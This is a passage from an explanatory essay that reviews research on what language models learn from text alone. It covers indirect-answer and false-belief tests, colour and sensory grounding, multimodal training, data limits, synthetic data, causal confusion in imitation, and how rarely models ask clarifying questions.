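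| Model | Training | No examples | Five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) | Base | 57.7% | 68.7% |
| Cohere (52 billion) | Base | 58.5% | 65.1% |
| Cohere (52 billion) | Instruction-tuned | 60.2% | 75.4% |
| GPT-4 | Post-trained | 81.8% | 82.0% |
| Qwen3 (0.6 billion) | Base | 63.8% | not tested |
| OLMo-2 (7 billion) | Base | 71.7% | not tested |
| OLMo-2 (32 billion) | Base | 75.5% | not tested |
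| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Post-trained | 85.8% | not tested |
| People | | 86.2% | |

Most of the ability to interpret an indirect answer seems to come from pretraining. Ruis and colleagues had extrapolated that a base model like GPT-3 would need 642 billion parameters to match people. OLMo-2 came within 11 percentage points of people with a twentieth of that number and, under the same conditions, beat every OpenAI model in the earlier study except GPT-4. *PUB* (2024), a broader benchmark, had found that tuned models' advantage over base models shrank as models grew, until the two performed comparably. Kwon's probes also detected a sender's wish almost perfectly in base models.

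This matters for Bender and Koller's argument, which concerns systems trained only to predict text. But the test does not prove that such systems learned the inference from ordinary conversation. Ruis and colleagues put their questions online, so a later pretraining corpus could include them. A corpus can also contain instructions paired with answers, which would give a "base" model some of the training that instruction tuning provides.

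Yu and colleagues also used a harder task to test models at successive stages of training. For example, a coworker asks, "Are you going to the gym?" One reply is a plain yes with an explanation, and the other is "Do I ever do anything else on a Friday?" The model must explain what the speaker intends by one reply and why someone might prefer it to the other. GPT-4o generated the replies and reference explanations, and three annotators kept 650 of the 1,298 pairs. GPT-4.1 then graded the models' explanations out of ten.

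Base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters scored about 6 on average. After training on example answers and then on preferences between answers, models generally scored 8 or more. In direct comparisons, GPT-4.1 chose the final version of the largest OLMo-2 model over its base version 86 per cent of the time, but chose the base version over the intermediate one, trained only on example answers, 57 per cent of the time.

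These grades are hard to interpret because the task rewards writing a good explanation as well as understanding the speaker. Post-training teaches models to write explanations that people like. Two trained annotators largely agreed with GPT-4.1's grades, but that doesn't show that the grades measure understanding. A base model that understood the joke about Fridays could still lose marks for explaining it badly. The older, simpler test largely avoids this problem by comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no", so it is better evidence of what models learn in pretraining.

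Post-training still improves results on either measure, but it may partly do so by teaching models to use an inference they can already make. In the cases where Kwon's models offered criticism despite detecting that someone wanted praise, better understanding would not have helped.

### Current models

Cao, Korhonen and Liu (2026), in *PILAPS*, gave both sets of questions to eight recent post-trained models, in English and in Chinese versions adapted to Chinese culture. The strongest, Gemini 3.5 Flash, averaged 97.5 per cent on Hu and colleagues' questions in English. It scored 85.8 per cent on the full collection of yes-or-no exchanges, about the same as the people in the earlier study.

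The researchers also wrote 60 new questions in each language about dialogue from a television comedy. Ten native speakers of each language answered them:

| English dialogue | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) | Native speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humour | 78% | 27% | 66% |
| Irony | 95% | 48% | 85% |
| Replies that break a rule of conversation | 87% | 47% | 79% |

Every model did worse on the dialogue than on the same kinds of question in Hu and colleagues' test. Most also did worse than the native speakers, but Gemini outperformed them on all three kinds of question in English and on two of the three in Chinese. Literal answers made up a larger share of the models' mistakes than of people's. A prompt asking the models to consider the speaker's state of mind reduced that share, but it often led them to another wrong answer and slightly lowered Gemini's overall score.

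Gemini's lead on humour is the least convincing of these results. The English dialogue comes from *The Big Bang Theory*, whose scripts are online, and the correct answer to each humour question is the original punchline. Cao and colleagues changed the characters' names and condensed the scenes to make the source harder to recognise, but they kept the wording of the dialogue. A model trained on the scripts might assign the real punchline a higher probability without understanding the joke. That training would help less with irony, because the researchers wrote those answers themselves.

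Scores also varied with the language of the test. The four models from Chinese developers averaged 67 per cent in English and 71 in Chinese, while the four from American developers averaged 66 in English and 56 in Chinese. Cao and colleagues suggest that this may reflect how much Chinese text each model was trained on, though the two groups differ in other ways as well. If so, part of this ability comes from learning the conventions of a particular language.

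*DRInQ* (Arai and Ren, 2026) keeps a question the same and changes the situation, to try to stop models from relying on the question's usual meaning. "Don't you feel cold?" means one thing when a timid guest says it to a host sitting by an open window, and something else in another scene. The wrong answers are mostly meanings the same question would have in other scenes, so a model can't pick the right one from the question alone. On 400 difficult items, the best of 12 models, OpenAI's o3, scored 67 per cent and GPT-5 scored 62, compared with 88 for people.

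The selection of items exaggerates this gap. Arai and Ren kept an item only if at least four of five annotators chose the same answer, and they treated that answer as correct. The annotators' accuracy therefore could not fall below 80 per cent. They then chose the 400 difficult items partly because models had disagreed with the annotators on them. On all 819 items, GPT-4o scored 82 per cent, though having generated the scenes may have helped it.

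The mistakes are still informative because they differ from those in Hu and colleagues' test. They show that a model can misread a speaker by finding a hidden meaning where there is none. In one scene, a confident older sibling asks a younger one struggling with heavy groceries, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People took this as an offer of help, but a model chose an answer that treated it as a put-down. Arai and Ren found that models often gave too much weight to one negative detail or drew a stronger conclusion than the scene supported.

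Real remarks can be harder still. *You Really Didn't Get That?* (2026) tested eight models on 4,735 questions drawn from comments on Chinese social media and the conversations around them. The models averaged 68.7 per cent, compared with 90.8 for people. They often recognised that a comment was ironic or playful but misjudged what the writer was using it to do. The average shows little about how well the best model did, but the test has the advantage of using comments by people who had their own reasons for writing them.

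### Where Sean looks for his book

Psychologists have long used false-belief tasks to test whether children understand that other people can be wrong. In one such task, Sean puts his book in a box and leaves the room. While he is away, Anna moves it to a basket. When he comes back for the book, he should look in the box, because he doesn't know it has moved.

Trott, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?*, used written stories of this kind to ask how far exposure to language alone could explain the human ability. They wrote 12 new stories, so that the model could not have seen them in training, and made 16 versions of each. In half of the versions, Sean watches Anna move the book, so he should look in the basket. A model that had merely learned that characters in such stories look in the old place would get half the answers wrong. The researchers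 also mentioned each location twice and varied which came first and which came last.

The main model, text-davinci-002, gave the right location the higher probability in 74.5 per cent of the 192 passages, while people were right 82.7 per cent of the time. Whether Sean had seen the move affected the model's probabilities even after the researchers accounted for the order of the locations. It affected people's answers more strongly, and the model's probabilities did not fully explain the effect on people. Trott and colleagues concluded that language exposure could account for some of the human ability but not all of it.

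The first half of that conclusion is less certain because the model was instruction-tuned after pretraining, so its score does not come from text alone. When Trott and colleagues had models write the missing word themselves, text-davinci-002 was right 73.4 per cent of the time and the base model, davinci, 60.4 per cent. Davinci was therefore right on 116 of 192 passages, where always naming the same location would give 96, and the passages are all variants of 12 stories. This is weak evidence that pretraining alone taught a model of this period to track beliefs. The result is also limited as evidence about people, because the model was trained on more than 200 billion words, about 2,000 times as many as a ten-year-old has heard.

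Text can give the model a misleading cue. After "Sean thinks the book is in the", it favoured the old location, but after "Sean goes to get the book from the", it favoured the new one. Trott and colleagues suggest that writers tend to mention what a person thinks when that person is wrong. Testing the model only on false beliefs, and only with the word "thinks", would have overestimated its ability to track beliefs.

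Later models did better on the standard stories. The survey *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which GPT-4 solved about as many false-belief tasks as six-year-old children did.

### A transparent bag

The same survey describes how the psychologist Tomer Ullman altered such tasks in 2023. In a standard version, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and believes it contains chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent so that the person could see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 still predicted that the person would believe it contained chocolate. He collected many cases in which the model passed the original task but failed after a small change like this. Stories of the standard type are common in print, so the model may have matched the altered story to these and given their usual ending.

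One reply is that people also make mistakes on altered questions, especially if they read quickly. Trott and colleagues' stories allow a partial check, because people also answered versions altered so that Sean watches the move and has no false belief. Their accuracy depends greatly on which participants are counted. Of the 1,156 participants, 513 wrongly answered at least one of two simple questions about where the book was at the start and at the end. Accuracy was 55.8 per cent across all participants, 73.1 per cent among those who named one of the two locations, which was slightly below the model's score, and 82.7 per cent among those who answered both simple questions correctly.

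The reply is therefore a fair answer to anyone who compares models with a reader who never makes mistakes. But someone who forgets where the book was has not shown that they misunderstand beliefs. Text-davinci-002 answered both of the simple questions correctly on 86 per cent of the items, so such lapses explain only part of its errors. A fair version of Ullman's test would ask both people and models what is in the bag and whether the bag is transparent, and count only the answers of those who got these facts right.

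A perfect score would not settle what the test measures. Trott and colleagues describe one view on which anything that passes the test has the ability it is meant to measure, as people often assume with infants and apes. On the opposite view, a language model can't have that ability, so its success shows that the test is flawed. Ullman thinks it is consistent to accept the test for people and reject it for models, because how one arrives at the answer matters.

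The philosopher Marta Halina has proposed a more practical approach for animals, which Trott and colleagues recommend for models. Researchers would vary why somebody can't see something, using closed eyes, a screen or a turned head, for example. If a subject treats all of these alike, it is less likely to be following a separate rule for each cue. A transparent bag belongs in the same series, and GPT-3.5 failed that test. But GPT-3.5 dates from 2022, and newer models could have learned Ullman's published examples too, so testing them requires unpublished alterations.

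### Context that the test writer supplies

Almost every item in these tests describes the part of the situation that determines what the speaker meant. In one item, Nate's wife is described as pointing at the garbage bag when she asks, "Are you going out?" If she had sent the question as a text message, it would not have mentioned the bag. Arai and Ren required each scene to contain enough information to single out one answer.

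The rule is sensible because a question with no determinate answer is hard to mark. But the tests therefore measure how well a reader infers M from U when the relevant part of C is also in writing. Cheng and Cotterell's analysis implies that little doubt about M should then remain. A model could score 100 per cent on all of these tests and still be unable to tell what a speaker meant when given only the message.

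The test writer also helps the model by choosing what to mention. A hallway might contain coats, shoes, unopened post and a dog that needs a walk, any of which could explain the question. The item mentions only a full bag of garbage, so a reader who wonders why it is there has almost found the answer. Collecting real comments reduces this problem but does not remove it, since *You Really Didn't Get That?* gives models a reconstruction of the preceding context, and somebody had to decide what to include.

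High scores show that a model can combine a remark with a described situation and reach the interpretation that most readers would. That is a large part of understanding a novel or a long email thread, where the text describes much of the situation. But the scores don't show whether a model can tell when the description gives too little context. Hu and colleagues came closest to testing this when they removed the stories, but they still counted only one answer as correct. Without the story about a quarrel in a car, a father who calls something pleasant may well mean it, and a good reader should give that meaning a high probability. To test this, researchers would need messages from people who could say afterwards what they had meant, and would have to score the probability a model gave to each meaning instead of only its best guess.

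## How far more text can replace perception

Knowing that a full bag of garbage will smell by morning helps in understanding what Nate's wife means when she points at it. People learn this by smelling garbage, but a text-only model has to learn it from writers who mostly assume that their readers have smelled it too. Researchers have tried to measure how much models learn about the perceptible world from text, and whether more text makes up for the missing senses.

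### How colour leaves a pattern in text

Writers mention orange and red in much the same company, such as sunsets, rust and embers, while navy turns up beside suits and uniforms. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures this by comparing how often two words occur near each other with how often they would by chance:

PMI(w, c) = log₂ [P(w, c) / (P(w) × P(c))]

If "sunset" occurs near "orange" eight times as often as expected by chance, their PMI is 3 bits. A program can list these values for each colour word and every possible neighbour. Colours that look alike tend to have similar lists, because the people who wrote the text could see them.

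Similarities between words are like a table of distances between towns. Anyone with the table can draw a map, but the table doesn't show which way is north or whether the map is a mirror image. On a flat map, the true positions of three towns that are not in a line are enough to determine both. A text-only model might likewise represent how similar colours are to one another without being able to pick out the red patch, just as it could not find the dogs in Bender and Koller's photographs.

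Models can also sometimes infer things that are absent from their training data. Piantadosi and Hill give the example of AlphaFold, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins. Its training data included no zinc ions, yet it often arranges a protein correctly around the place where one belongs.

Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, tested whether BERT and two similar models represent colours that look alike in similar ways. They used a survey in which 51 people had named 330 colour chips to place each colour word in a space where distance matches how different two colours look. Each word's position was the average position of the chips that people called by that name. They then compared these positions with the models' activations for the 18 most common colour words.

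One test amounts to judging which of two colours is more like a third. BERT's best layer had a rank correlation of 0.24 with the colour space, so it agreed with human vision about 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The smallest version of BERT scored only 0.08, which suggests that larger models capture more of the arrangement of colours, although much simpler word vectors scored 0.23.

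In a second test, a linear formula predicted each chip's colour from BERT's activations. It explained 76 percentage points more of the variation than it did after the researchers shuffled the colours. This result is weaker evidence of what BERT learned from text than the first test's, because Abdou and colleagues represented each chip by averaging the activations for the words that people had used for it. Two chips that most people called "purple" would have similar representations even if the activations for each word were random numbers, and shuffling the colours does not rule this out. Simple PMI lists did nearly as well, at 70 to 72 points.

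The study also suggests which text helps. Colour words that often appear in fixed phrases, such as "Red Army" and "Black Death", matched the colour space less well, and words that describe a wide variety of things matched it better. Words that appeared more often in plain statements such as "The banana is yellow" had no detectable advantage. The arrangement of colour words seems to come from many incidental uses, which are plentiful in a large corpus.

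### Ratings of taste, touch and movement

Colour is only one part of perception, and people write about it often. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared models' ratings of about 4,400 words with ratings from thousands of people. Some questions were about feelings and general properties, such as how arousing a flower is or how easy it is to imagine. Others were about how much people experience a flower through each of six senses, or through actions with each of five body parts. The models first answered that they had no body, so the researchers asked how much "human beings" experience each thing. The ratings therefore test how accurately a model can describe human experience.

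As a benchmark, the researchers used how well one person's ratings agree with another's. The table counts the dimensions on which a model's agreement with people was not detectably lower than that:

| Model | Training data | Feelings and general properties (7) | Senses (6) | Movement (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM 2 | Text | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | Text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |
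| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Text and images | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The two text-only models fell short on every question about the senses or movement. Xu and colleagues suggest that text describes movement less often, or that knowledge of it depends more on having a body. The first explanation would be reporting bias, since writers rarely mention how their bodies are moving.

Better training on text may account for much of what images seemed to contribute to GPT-4's success on questions about the senses. GPT-4's agreement with people improved most over GPT-3.5's on dimensions closely related to vision, which suggests that images helped. The strength of this relationship accounted for 70 per cent of the variation in improvement between dimensions, compared with 26 per cent for Google's two models. But GPT-4 also improved greatly on taste, which has almost no correlation with vision in people's ratings. Xu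 and colleagues later found that DeepSeek-V3, which learned from text, performed about as well as GPT-4.

*Contextualized sensorimotor norms* describes a study in which further training on some of the human sensory ratings substantially improved models' performance, which is another reason not to treat the first results as a fixed limit. A few ratings may work like the known towns on the map, fixing how an existing arrangement relates to human experience, but they still have to come from people who can taste and touch.

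Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, tested 21 models, including much newer ones. When the models rated 751 nouns on 14 dimensions, the best model's ratings had a correlation of about 0.76 with people's, compared with an estimated 0.89 between groups of people. Larger models did better. The researchers also asked the models for the first four properties or situations that came to mind for abstract nouns such as "justice". They sorted the answers into categories, such as sensations and feelings, and compared how often each category came up for each word in the models' answers and in people's. The best model's correlation with people was 0.37, compared with an estimated 0.97 between people, and larger models did no better.

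The models gave more word associations than people did and mentioned feelings and other inner states less often. Part of the difference could come from translation, because the original participants had responded to German nouns. But a second experiment with different words gave a similar result, 0.33 against 0.91. Some of the models tested were current ones that also learn from images, so a lack of images can't fully explain the difference. Like Kwon's models, which often didn't use a wish that a probe could detect, these models have knowledge that they don't use as people do. A model may answer correctly when asked whether people connect "home" with safety, but not use that connection when reading a letter from someone who wants to go home.

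### Whether pictures save words

These comparisons use finished models that differ in many ways. In *Visual Grounding Helps Learn Word Meanings in Low-Data Regimes*, Zhuang, Fedorenko and Andreas (2023) trained small models from scratch on datasets ranging from 4,300 to 2.1 million captioned images, with 100,000 to 50 million tokens of caption text. Some models learned from the captions alone, some from images paired with whole captions, and some from images paired with single words from the captions.

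With little data, the models that learned from images and single words were better than the caption-only models at judging which words are related and at predicting features, such as apples being edible. By 50 million tokens, the caption-only models had caught up or moved ahead. The image-and-word models were worse throughout at identifying grammatical categories and relations such as opposites. They also did worse on verbs, probably because a still photograph shows little of an action.

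A model trained on both images and full captions did hardly any better than one trained on captions alone. It judged the relations between words almost exactly as the caption-only model did, which suggests that it learned them mainly from the text. Zhuang and colleagues conclude that the methods they tested don't combine the two sources well, not that the sources are redundant. The comparison also favours text somewhat, because captions describe visible things more often than most writing does. *Language with Vision* (2022) reports that images improved simple word vectors trained on two small text collections, which fits Zhuang and colleagues' finding that images helped when there was little data.

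In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang, Orhan and Lake (2024) trained a network on what one child saw and heard, rather than on captioned pictures. They used 61 hours of video from a camera the child wore at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The network learned to match video frames with the words somebody was saying at the time, about 37,500 utterances in all. Given a word such as "ball" and four pictures from the recordings, the network chose the right picture 62 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by chance. When the researchers scrambled which words went with which frames, it did no better than chance.

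The octopus could not pick out a coconut because it lacked this ability, and the network acquired some of it from about one per cent of a child's waking hours. No amount of unpaired text could provide the same training. But the test covered only 22 kinds of visible things, and the network did not learn to hold a conversation. A few hours of paired experience can link some words to things without teaching much about what people want when they use those words.

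Training on text can also make later visual learning easier. In *Learning to See Before Seeing*, Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained models with between 340 million and 13 billion parameters on up to 100 billion tokens of web text. They then connected each model to a network that processes images and trained the combination on a fixed set of captioned images and instructions. Models trained on more text generally answered questions about pictures better. But reading text and charts in images improved much more with the size of the model than with the amount of text, and the smaller models' performance on spatial questions stopped improving early.

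The researchers also trained 16 models of the same size, each on 30 billion tokens of a different kind of text. Models trained on code, mathematics and academic writing, or on writing about art and food, did best on questions about space, depth and counting. In further experiments, a small amount of text describing the visible world was crucial, but the benefit of adding more soon levelled off, whereas additional text containing reasoning continued to help. If this holds for larger models, they learn most of what they can about appearances from descriptions fairly early, and later gains come from learning to reason about what a picture shows.

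Han and colleagues also found that models can answer some questions about pictures from language alone. Someone who reads "What colour is the banana?" can guess the answer without seeing the picture. Better scores after training on more text may therefore partly reflect better guesses, and the models still needed images before anyone could ask them about a particular photograph.

### A million sentences and 36 trillion tokens

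Children need far less language than models do. Zhuang and colleagues cite an estimate that a child hears about a million sentences in the first three years. Trott and colleagues, comparing children with GPT-3, use a figure of roughly 100 million words heard by age ten. Alibaba reported in 2025 that it trained Qwen3 on about 36 trillion tokens. At three words per four tokens, that is 27 trillion words, or 270,000 times as many as the ten-year-old has heard.

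The ratio shows that current training is very inefficient if the aim is to learn what a ten-year-old knows. It doesn't show that a model needs so much text for this, since the model also learns contract law, organic chemistry and dozens of languages from the same 36 trillion tokens. It also doesn't show that the child's senses make the difference, because children also have brains shaped by evolution, and people who talk with them and respond to what they do.

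If vision were the main reason, blind children should need far more language than sighted ones. Yet people who are blind from birth acquire rich knowledge even of visual words, and Abdou and colleagues cite evidence that they have a striking grasp of which colours are similar. This suggests that no single sense is essential for most word meanings, but it does not show that text alone would be enough, because blind people still have touch, hearing and a body.

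Counting words also leaves out everything the child sees. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has argued that a four-year-old has taken in about 50 times as many bytes of data through the eyes as the largest language models of early 2024 had read. That number overstates the child's advantage, because one moment of looking at a kitchen is almost the same as the next. But it shows that the comparison can reverse when data is measured in bytes instead of words.

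A better test would give models the same modest amount of language with and without pictures. In 2024, the BabyLM Challenge, an annual competition for training models on no more than 100 million words, included a category for models that also learned from images. No entry in that category beat the organisers' baseline models. Like the results of Zhuang and colleagues, this suggests that researchers don't yet know how to use pictures to reduce the number of words a model needs by as much as children's learning would require.

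### Whether text and image models end up alike

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed that as neural networks grow and learn from more data, their representations converge on a shared model of reality, whether they learn from text or images. If so, enough text might eventually replace images in training.

Their main evidence comes from comparing neighbours. Take a collection of captioned images. For each image, find the k other images that a vision model represents most similarly. For its caption, find the k captions that a language model represents most similarly. Then count how many items appear in both lists:

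agreement = the average, over all items, of (number of shared neighbours) / k

In a comparison using 1,024 items and 10 neighbours, Huh and colleagues found that language models that predicted text better also matched vision models more closely. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) reports that the two kinds of model share semantic distinctions that match human judgments.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with more items in *Back into Plato's Cave*. With the original 1,024 items, agreement between a vision model and a language model was 0.135, or just over one shared neighbour in ten. Chance would give about one in a hundred for a set of that size. With 15 million items, agreement fell to 0.008, or fewer than one shared neighbour in a hundred.

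This is probably because a small collection offers few close matches. If it contains only three pictures of cars, both models will group them together. In a collection of millions, the vision model may match a car with others photographed from the same angle, while the language model matches its caption with captions about the same make. A larger collection makes the test harder for any pair of models, but agreement between two vision models stayed stable. Text–image agreement also stayed stable when Koepke and colleagues let the number of neighbours grow with the collection, to one per cent of the items. They conclude that the models share broad categories but organise the details within them differently. They also found that recent, stronger language models no longer agree more closely with vision models.

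Even between two language models, some of the similarity comes from the shared design of the networks. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) used another measure of similarity, on which trained language models scored 0.612 and untrained ones, with random weights, scored 0.864. This result doesn't directly concern text and images, and Koepke and colleagues note that the measure is sensitive to network size.

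Experiments that change what a model does give a more favourable result. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) finds, for each word, the direction in a model's activations that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. A single rotation, fitted on some of the words, mostly lined up the directions in language and vision models. The researchers then took a word's direction from a text-only model, rotated it and added it to the activations for one region of an image in a model that handles both text and pictures. That model then named a different object in that region.

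This is stronger evidence than a similarity score, because the borrowed direction had the expected effect. However, the model that received it had also learned from language, so some of the match may come from text that both models were trained on. Changing the named object also requires only the broad categories that Koepke and colleagues found the models to share. Broad categories are often enough to recover a writer's purpose. A model can infer why a guest wants a window closed without representing exactly how the window looks, but it may need to represent the exact shade when a buyer complains that a sofa isn't the green in the photograph.

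### How much text is left

The supply of text also limits how much more models can train on. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos et al., 2024) estimates the stock of usable public text written by people at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 per cent interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate is adjusted for quality and for the benefit of training on some of the text more than once. If training sets kept growing at their past rate, developers would use all of it between 2026 and 2032. Qwen3 was trained on 36 trillion tokens, so the central estimate leaves room for about three more doublings.

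This stock excludes private messages and emails, which developers generally can't use without permission. These contain many of the requests, quarrels and misunderstandings in which people's purposes matter most. A shortage of text may have less effect on what models learn about how things look, if Han and colleagues are right that adding descriptions of the visible world soon stops helping. The shortage matters more for things people rarely write about, since each new trillion tokens may mention them only a few times.

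Developers increasingly supplement human writing with synthetic text, which language models generate. Write W for the facts about the world, D for the human text that a model learned from, and S for the text it then generates. If the model learned only from D and nothing else affects its output, then

I(W; S) ≤ I(W; D)

The synthetic text can't contain more information about the world than the human text did. A model can write a thousand descriptions of how crushed coriander seed smells, but it can only rearrange or embellish what somebody reported.

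Synthetic text can still help a model learn, because information in a corpus may be hard to extract. The reconstructed reasoning that improved a small model's mathematics is one example. Han and colleagues describe another, in which language models wrote programs that draw scenes, and vision systems trained on the pictures could then process real photographs. The language models had learned about shapes and layouts from text, and drawing turned that knowledge into a form a vision system could use.

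Repeated copying has the opposite effect. Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, trained successive models on their predecessors' output and found that rare cases disappeared first. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, found that keeping the original human text alongside the synthetic text prevented this loss. Keeping the human text preserves the information in D but doesn't add to it.

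The limit no longer applies once something outside the text affects what goes into the new training set. A developer can run generated code and keep only the programs that work, or ask a cook to try generated recipes and discard the ones that fail. The new information then comes from the computer that ran the code or the cook who tasted the food.

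## What acting and conversing add to text

A cook who tries a friend's recipe finds out whether the cake rises. If she isn't sure what size of cup the friend meant by "a cup of flour", she can ask. A language model in pretraining can only read about what other people tried and asked.

### Mistaking one's own choice for evidence

A model that learns to act by reading about experts can make a mistake that doesn't arise while it is only reading. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert always opens the box with the prize because somebody has told her which one. The model learns from many records of which box she opened and what she found, but the records leave out the tip.

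The model can predict the expert as well as anyone could. Before she moves, it gives each box a probability of 1/2. When she opens box 1, her choice reveals where the prize is:

P(prize in 1 | she opens 1) = (1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0) = 1

Now suppose the model has to choose a box itself by doing what it predicts the expert would do. It has no tip, so it picks at random. If it applies the same formula to its own pick, it assigns a probability of 1 to finding the prize, although its chance is still one half. The expert's choice was evidence because she knew where the prize was, but the model's pick was random.

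Ortega and colleagues' remedy is to treat the model's own choice as an intervention, which statisticians mark with the word "do":

P(prize in 1 | do(open 1)) = P(prize in 1) = 1/2

The model should learn from what it finds in the box, but not from its own choice of box. More records of the same kind won't correct the error, because the expert finds the prize in every one.

The error can also persist despite bad results. Ortega and colleagues simulated five slot machines, of which the best pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. Their expert plays the best machine 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. Suppose a model imitating this expert plays machine 3 and loses. The loss should lower the model's probability that machine 3 is the best from 20 to 8 per cent. If the model also treats its own choice as if the expert had made it, the probability rises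 to 33 per cent, and each further loss on that machine raises it again. In two of three simulated runs, a model that made this error kept returning to a wrong machine. A model that treated its choices as interventions was mostly playing the best machine by the end of all three runs.

When a model writes, the hidden tip is whatever a human writer would have known or wanted. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". People who name an author in print usually know who it is, so the model may then treat the name as established and repeat it. In the sum over writers, it has updated p(z | prefix) on its own guess as if an informed writer had written it. This does no harm in fiction like the text about sentient rutabagas, which had no real author for Andreas's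 model to be wrong about, but a model can name the wrong author for a research paper.

Ortega and colleagues expect the error to be negligible when the rest of the text reveals what was hidden, for example if the user had pasted in the paper's title page. The error should be largest when the text reveals little about the situation, which is also when a writer's intent is hardest to recover.

Records of other people can also mislead a model about what it could achieve itself. Douglas and colleagues describe a game in which a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, an opening heart wins half the time whatever follows, and any other sequence loses. Among players who choose at random, an opening diamond wins a quarter of the time, so two-thirds of the winners open with a heart. A model asked to play like a winner will therefore open with a heart two-thirds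 of the time. Yet it would always win if it opened with a diamond, because it would then copy the winners who opened that way, all of whom chose two more diamonds.

Retraining the model on its own winning games corrects this. Its probability of opening with a diamond rises from 1/3 to 1/2, 2/3 and then 4/5 over three rounds. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeating this retraining leads to the best strategy in the limit and removes the error about the boxes. Their proof covers games with a clear reward, and their experiments used small examples. They suggest that the same mechanism partly explains why base models become better assistants after further training on their own outputs.

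### Learning to experiment by reading

Many texts record people who didn't know the answer and had to find out. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a learner could learn to investigate by studying such records. The researchers generated systems of five variables, A to E, in which changing one variable could affect others. An expert program changed each variable in turn and observed the effects, then used the results to make a chosen variable as large as possible. A neural network learned to imitate the program solely from records of what it did.

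The network trained only on systems where D had no effect on E. It then acted in new systems where D strongly influenced E. It carried out the experiments and earned close to the best possible score, which it could not have done by repeating familiar answers. In a larger version with ten variables, where only five mattered each time, it also learned to experiment on just those five, even when that combination had not appeared in its training.

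This is consistent with Ortega and colleagues. The expert with the boxes knew the answer before she acted, whereas Lampinen and colleagues' expert began with no more information about each system than the learner had. Its early choices therefore revealed no extra information about the system, and its later ones depended on results included in the records.

Passive learning of this kind works only if the learner can act when somebody uses it and its training data includes other people's interventions and their results. Explanations also help. In another task, a network that had to find out whether colour, shape or texture earned a reward learned less readily without them. Lampinen and colleagues also trained networks on examples in which the rewarded object was unique in all three respects, so the examples alone could not show which one mattered. Networks that also learned to predict explanations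 mentioning shape later chose the object with the unique shape when a different object was unique in each respect.

The researchers gave a written version of this task to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter base model trained only on text. The prompt contained four worked examples, in which the rewarded property was always one of the same two. When the third property was rewarded instead, Chinchilla could find it by experiment, but only if the examples included explanations or written reasoning. The task was easier than most real settings because the researchers had selected examples that worked well on the familiar properties, and the model only had to choose among listed actions.

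A clarifying question is also an experiment, since the person asking prompts a speaker and observes the response. Text contains many such exchanges, as when a customer asks for "the usual size" and the shopkeeper checks whether she means the paint or the brush. A text-only model could therefore learn how people ask what somebody meant, although it cannot ask anyone during training.

### What infants learn from a live speaker

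Children learn language from people who respond to them. In *Foreign-Language Experience in Infancy* (2003), Kuhl, Tsao and Liu had Mandarin speakers read to and play with nine-month-old American infants in 12 sessions of 25 minutes. Afterwards, these infants distinguished two similar Mandarin sounds better than infants who had similar sessions in English. Infants who received the Mandarin material as video or audio recordings did no better than the English group.

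In *Skype Me!* (2014), Roseberry, Hirsh-Pasek and Golinkoff found that two-year-olds learned new verbs from a live video call but not from a recording of someone else's call. The speaker was on a screen both times, so the children probably learned because she responded to them, although recordings may simply hold an infant's attention less well.

Joint attention, in which two people attend to the same thing together, helps children learn what words refer to. Tomasello and Farrar (1986), in *Joint Attention and Early Language*, found that 17-month-olds learned an object's name better if they were already attending to the object than if an adult used the name to redirect their attention. Baldwin (1991), in *Infants' Contribution to the Achievement of Joint Reference*, had an adult look at one toy and name it while the infant looked at another. Infants of 16 to 19 months often checked where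 the adult was looking, and they generally avoided attaching the name to the wrong toy.

The infants in Baldwin's research used evidence of the speaker's intent that a transcript would have left out, but her results don't show that a machine needs it. Language models learn vocabulary and grammar from text alone, which no infant does, and the network trained on one child's video linked words to objects though it couldn't respond to anyone. The infant studies are better evidence about why children need so little language than about what can be learned from a great deal of it.

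### How rarely models ask

A model trained on text about clarifying questions might still not ask any. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh and colleagues (2024) had models take the next turn in existing human conversations, such as lessons and emotional support chats. They counted how often the models asked for clarification, showed understanding, or followed up on what the other person had said. The models did these things 77.5 per cent less often than people, and training on human preferences between replies reduced the rate further.

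The following year, in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh and colleagues studied logs of people using language models. Models were a third as likely as people to start a clarification and a sixteenth as likely to make a follow-up request. Failures early in a conversation also predicted later breakdowns.

Clarifying questions are not always helpful, since someone who asks for the capital of Spain just wants the answer. But the difference shows that a model can score well on tests of implied meaning and still be poor at repairing misunderstandings. Those tests supply context that a speaker in conversation would often have to ask for.

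### A request in instalments

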